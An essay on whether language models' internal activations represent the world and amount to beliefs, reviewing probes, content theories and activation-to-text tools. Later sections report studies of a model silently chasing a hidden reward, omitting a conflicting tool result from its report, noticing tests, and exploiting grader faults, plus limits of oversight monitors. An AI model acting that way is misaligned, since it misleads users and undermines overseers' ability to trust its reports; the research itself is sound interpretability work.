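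Some authors think the content is something other than the city. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a language model as a scientific model and argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers have defined, rather than the world directly. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proposes that language models imitate the simplified picture of the world people think with, not the world itself.

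*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) questions whether we should look for a single link between a network's internal state and a city. People have mapped, governed, visited and argued about Paris, and the text contains traces of all this. Depending on the context, the word "Paris" may activate a profile of a capital, a cultural centre or a historical power, or a contrast with Paris, Texas. This fits the evidence that features split into narrower ones. But these profiles could all be about the same city, just as a person can think of Paris as a capital at one time and as a holiday destination at another.

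*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get around the grounding problem instead of solving it. When a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, we have to map this output to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France before we can say whether it is true. The text the model learned from already had content for people, which would explain why its answers are useful to us even if none of its inner states referred to anything.

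Experiments can exclude some of these answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe studies in which probes recovered the locations of cities and countries from language models better than chance, and did so more accurately from larger models. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between a model's states and a map isn't enough for the states to represent places. It then clarifies what else is needed and concludes that language models may well represent the world.

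The Othello experiments suggest a further test. Researchers could change the state for "Paris" so that probes put the city where Madrid is, then ask the model about distances, neighbouring countries and the direction to Rome. If all the answers changed as they would if Paris were moved on a map, the model would be using the arrangement of its states to stand in for an arrangement of places. That would count strongly against the view that the state is only about which words tend to occur near "Paris". The state could still be about *the map that people's writings imply*, which differs from the real one only where people have made mistakes.

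Such mistakes provide another test. Suppose that most texts give the wrong date for the building of a bridge in Paris, and a few careful ones give the right date. A model trained only to predict text should usually give the wrong date. Raters who consult the city's records then train it to answer accurately. If it starts to give the right date for this and other bridges that the raters never asked about, researchers could look for a state that causes the change. If removing that state brought back the popular mistakes, this would be good evidence that training had selected the state for tracking the facts about Paris rather than what people usually write.

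Coelho Mollo and Millière could then say that the state is about Paris, because their theory bases content on what training selected. Egan could accept the same evidence and reply that it justifies the gloss "Paris" for anyone who wants accurate answers about the city. They might both be wrong to expect such a familiar content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided in a scientific theory of content, but in their blog post they take seriously the possibility that models have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts. If so, a researcher who tested only *the city*, *the word* and *what people write* would be choosing among the wrong candidates, and success with one would show only that it was the closest of the three.

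## From "the network encodes it" to "the model believes it"

Even if researchers established that a state in a language model is about Paris, it would not follow that the model believes anything about Paris. Someone who believes that Paris is in France takes a whole claim to be true and relies on it when answering questions or buying a train ticket. Yet people easily move from saying that a state is about something to saying that the model believes something. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tells the public that the activations of its language model, Claude, "encode Claude's thoughts". This phrase combines "encode", which may be a technical term here, with the ordinary word "thoughts".

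### Sixteen propositions and one more

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some networks contain nothing that could be a belief. They trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", and another to judge the same sixteen plus a seventeenth. Both learned to answer correctly, but their weights differed throughout. Neither network had a part that stored only "dogs have fur", and the second network had no part that stored only the extra proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs.

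Egan's reply, *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no separate parts that we can interpret as representing individual propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition causes nothing in the network's computation.
3. According to everyday psychology, particular beliefs have particular effects.
4. So if the best models of human thinking are networks of this kind, everyday psychology is false.

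Step 3 reflects how people explain what others do. Alice may want to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but we can say that she went to her office because she wanted to send e-mail. Henry may wake from a nap and have forgotten only that he unplugged the phone. Egan accepts most of this, but notes that Henry will also have forgotten that he unplugged something.

Her main objection is that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. A representation spread over many units can still have effects, and a network may even gain or lose it separately. In an invented example, a network stores three claims, p, q and r. The input patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1) for p, (1, −1, 1, −1) for q and (1, 1, −1, −1) for r. The network multiplies each of the four inputs by its own weight and adds the results. An output of 1 means "true" and 0 means no opinion.

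With the weights (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), the output is 1 for all three claims. Subtracting a quarter of r's pattern changes every weight, giving (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The output for r falls to 0 while the outputs for p and q stay at 1, so the network has "forgotten" only r.

In the example, removing r leaves the answers to p and q unchanged because the three patterns are at right angles. If the patterns overlapped, removing r would also disturb those answers. So networks can store claims with different degrees of separateness, and failing to find a separate part for each claim doesn't tell us how separately a network stores them.

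Egan adds that everyday psychology could survive even if step 2 were true of the network theory. Molecular geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the chemical structures that make up the gene may, taken together, have no special importance in biochemistry. Beliefs might likewise be causes in everyday psychology without appearing in the laws of a lower-level theory. This fits her wider view that everyday psychology makes no claim about inner architecture. But something must still make it true that Alice went because of the e-mail and not to see her assistant. Egan suggests that the beliefs active at a given moment may correspond to the current pattern of activation, which would then differ between the two cases.

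### Facts and neurons in language models

Later research on language models bears mainly on step 1. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on the model GPT-J, which continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer did the most to bring "Paris" back, apart from restoring those at the last step before the output. When the researchers adjusted that layer's weights, the model produced "Rome" instead, and it also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

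An edit that makes a network place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changes something narrower than a belief. After such an edit, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not lead to "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could say where it is and could also name it when asked which tower Rome has. So although the edit looks like replacing one belief with another, it doesn't show that networks store beliefs separately.

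Researchers have also questioned the assumption that single hidden units are uninterpretable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a companion essay offered as a working hypothesis, Cammarata reports that design improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of a vision model easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an older model.

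Ramsey, Stich and Garon wrote about networks whose hidden units have no plausible interpretation, so their argument may not apply directly to these models. But a neuron that responds to Colorado represents at most a topic, and no one can believe a topic. Egan mentions simple networks in which a unit for *dog*, a unit for *fur* and the connection between them could together represent that all dogs have fur. Interpretable neurons would count against step 1 only if researchers also found connections like that one for individual propositions.

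### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from a practical difficulty. To find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely, we can let them choose one and pay them a dollar if it is true. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

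- **Accuracy:** the tags are mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence:** the tags fit together. If "Paris is in France" is tagged as true, "Paris is not in France" should be tagged as false, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the tags affect the model's output in the way that beliefs would.

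Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. Requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text would be much harder to test, though it might seem fairer. To test whether a model uses its representation of truth, researchers could ask it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If they shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that its answer depended on whether that state marked the claim as true. The test is harder when the model's aims are unknown, because a model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs.

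Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. They say these critics confuse a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, for example, yet people track the truth about many things.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own, because other properties of sentences can pass the same test. For example, a tag for *what most Westerners believe* would match the truth on nearly every settled question. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to *true* instead of *horse*. It also affects Harding's conditions, which largely overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

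Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity, unlike the other three conditions, for a pragmatic reason, which is that researchers can't make much use of a representation if they have to search for it afresh for every subject. They grant that a model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense. After all, a person whose brain stores facts about cities and numbers differently still has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein's use of "belief" therefore combines the everyday idea of a guide to action with a condition that suits researchers.

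### Truth and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

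The table shows how a probe could go wrong.

| Statement | Do the city and country match? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two might detect a match instead of truth. It would then be wrong about every negated statement.

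Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault lay more in the models than in the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting a probe as successful if it merely ranked true statements above false ones more often than chance. The probes failed on all six topics in the weakest models, versions of Llama 2 7B, and succeeded on all six in the most capable one, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

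A probe's results also depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe on each layer of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong. In the middle layers, the probes worked for both. The early layers seem to encode whether the city matches its stated location, and later layers seem to combine that with the "not". For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and asking the model to assess correctness changed the directions that the probes found.

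Language models may still represent truth despite the original failure. But the later results don't show that they represent it uniformly, since a method that works on statements about cities in one layer may fail on statements about sums.

A good representation does not guarantee good answers either. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared probes with answers in base models, which are trained only to predict text. It measured the separation between true and false statements in standard deviations, with a negative number meaning that false statements scored higher. In the base model Apertus 1.5 8B, probes classified every negated statement about geography correctly, with a separation of 4.54. The model's own answers scored −0.88, so they tended to favour the false statements. A probe trained on simple statements also tended to favour them, scoring −1.43. After the model was trained on example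 answers, this kind of probe scored 3.05.

One explanation is that the base model's answers depended on the match regardless of the "not", although the study didn't check this for each statement. Models can be sensitive to negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), researchers found a direction for negation in English sentences and used it to add or remove negation in four languages, with success rates from 48 to 100 per cent.

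The Apertus base model meets the standard of accuracy on these statements but fails the standard of use. If a person could reliably tell that "Paris is not in Japan" is true but called it false, we would suspect a lie or a slip of the tongue. The model's behaviour needs neither explanation, because the state the probes read may not be the one that produced its answers.

### Propositional interpretability

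Truth probes deal only with something like belief. Chalmers argues that researchers should try to identify a model's propositional attitudes more generally, and calls this propositional interpretability. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because *kill* and *humans* could be part of either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since a model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

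Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

The idea comes from what philosophers call radical interpretation. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis's 1974 version starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl. Nobody will ever have all those facts about a real person, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network.

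Behaviour alone often fits several interpretations. If a model gives a user the wrong date for a battle, it might believe the date and aim to inform, or disbelieve it and aim to please. Davidson and Lewis reduced such uncertainty with a principle of charity. In Davidson's version, the interpreter assumes that most beliefs of the person being interpreted are true, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare their standard of accuracy to this assumption. Evidence from inside the model could reduce the uncertainty further. If a state that usually guides the model's answers marks the date as false, it becomes more likely that the model disbelieves the date and aims to please.

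Deriving attitudes from computational facts also requires a theory of content. Chalmers says that most theories rely on what information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Information explains the content of perception well, but is less helpful for concepts such as addition or democracy. Use explains those concepts better but often leaves their content indeterminate. There is no complete theory, and Chalmers hopes that work on AI will help to develop one.

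Chalmers proposes generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind, to avoid the objection that models have no minds and so have no attitudes. Even a thermostat has such attitudes when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. This makes the project easier to start, but we can conclude less from a thought log. If "goal" means only what it means for a thermostat, the entry "Goal: mislead the user" doesn't justify treating the model as we would treat a dishonest person. Chalmers separates this project from the question of whether AI systems have genuine beliefs, and thinks that disputes about what counts as "really" believing are partly about words.

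Another objection is that we could predict everything a model does from its algorithm. Chalmers agrees that this may be possible in principle and may often be more accurate. But people might not be able to follow an explanation based on the algorithm, and it would not give the model's reasons or show what different cases have in common. Egan could accept all this and say it describes a useful gloss.

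Another difficulty is that content may depend on a system's surroundings, as in the example of water and twater. Chalmers suggests including facts about the surroundings when they are known, and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". This seems adequate for most practical purposes, but it is less helpful if content depends on history, as Millikan holds.

### Turning activations into sentences

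The methods Chalmers reviewed could mostly test only for propositions researchers had thought of in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool without this restriction. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a few short passages of text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the vector from the text alone.

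Training reduces the average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², the squared distance between the original vector **h** and its reconstruction **ĥ**. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing gives an error of 1 and reconstruction gives 0.3, the text has captured 70 per cent of the variation. The finished tools captured 60 to 80 per cent.

This procedure doesn't reward text for being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained the pair on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This kept the text readable, but it also taught the tool to write in terms of thoughts before it was rewarded for reconstructing anything. The researchers acknowledge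 that this initial training introduces unknown biases.

They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text, shuffling it or translating it into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in what the text ordinarily means.

They also tested whether the text describes states that affect behaviour. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The tool's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar changes elsewhere in the text, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time.

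In another test, the user asked for an odd number while the instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's text and altered the activations accordingly, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is closer to what we expect of a belief, because the edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor the answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

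The tool often produces false claims about the model's input text. For example, its output for a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

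Claims about what a model believes can't be checked against a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude recognised when it was being tested. They write that its true belief is "unobservable", so they changed conditions that ought to affect it. They examined 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the tool's text mentioned a test at any of them. More than 5 per cent of transcripts were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these the model's own output never mentioned a test. The rate was 4 per cent in ordinary coding sessions. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected.

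This is good evidence that the measure responds to something relevant, but the percentages mean little. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test at one point in a thousand, it would still flag about 5 per cent of transcripts when examining 50 points in each. In one evaluation that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the tool detected awareness less often than the model expressed it openly.

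The researchers also tried the tool on a model trained to exploit known faults in the system that graded it, so they knew the right answer. An automated investigator using the tool could discover the hidden motive without seeing the training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it might have drawn on what it had already learned about the faults as well as on the activation. A version of the tool trained on a later layer named individual faults but not the general motive, which suggests that the activation does affect the tool's output.

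Other tools have different trade-offs. Activation oracles answer a researcher's questions about an activation, but rewording a question changed their scores by up to 10 per cent in the same study, and the question can suggest an answer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" that uses a single linear map to read concepts from a middle layer. The lens has less scope to produce made-up content, but it produces words instead of whole claims.

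Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is pursuing such methods despite their faults. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

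### What would make a translation correct

When a tool translates an activation into the sentence "the user is a native Russian speaker", we can ask whether the user is one and whether the activation represents the user as one. The answers can differ. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the tool's text suggested that the model took the user to be Russian. If the user was English, the sentence was false, but it may have correctly described the model's mistake. Counting false sentences therefore doesn't directly measure how often the tool mistranslates activations.

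On a reductive view, a translation is correct if it gives the content that the activation already has because of its causes, functions or history. Good reconstruction doesn't establish this. If a horse and a cow at night produced the same activation, "there is a horse" and "there is a horse or a cow at night" could lead to equally good reconstructions. The tool would probably produce the shorter sentence because people write that way. A follower of Shea or Millikan would have to examine the training of both the model and the tool to find out whether that translation was correct.

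Egan's comparison of belief reports with temperature readings applies almost literally to the tool, since the reconstructor takes a sentence and returns a vector. On her view, an auditor and a linguist might reasonably prefer different translations of the same vector, as long as both are consistent with the causal facts.

A pluralist would ask what the person using the tool wants to know. If the text lets a reader guess the user's occupation, the activation carries that information. If editing the text changes the rhyme in the expected way, the model also uses the information. The same sentence can be correct about what the activation carries but wrong about what the model uses, and the tool's output doesn't indicate which sense applies.

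### "The model knows this is false"

When we say that someone knows a claim is false, we imply that they believe it is false and can take this into account. If they have just asserted the claim, we also suggest that they are lying. Williams and colleagues list it as an open question whether current models have the states that lying requires. A case from the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how much the evidence can leave undecided.

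A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions were to report results accurately, but it answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Text produced from the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. Tracing how internal features contributed to the output also showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

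References to deception and incorrectness appeared in the text only where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That seems right, and their finding about recurring claims also implies that a theme that appears at only one point deserves less trust.

So a reader may conclude that the model had information about both numbers and that its own calculation mostly determined the answer. "It knew that its report was inaccurate" is a somewhat stronger claim, and "it intended to mislead the user" is a much stronger one. The instructions had presented the tool's output as hidden from the user, so researchers could test for an intention to mislead by telling the model that the user can see the output. If the model then mentioned the conflict across many such tasks, this would suggest that it had kept quiet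 because it expected not to be found out.

Without evidence of this kind, "the model knows this is false" may mean only that a probe can separate true statements from false ones, as in the Apertus base model. Asking that model to be more honest might change nothing, because it may need further training before its answers depend on this information. The word "knows" is more useful if the state that marks a claim as false also guides the model's answers elsewhere, and still separates true from false when claims are negated or reworded. We then have reason to look for what led the model to write the claim anyway, such as a reward for pleasing the user, rather than for a gap in its training data.
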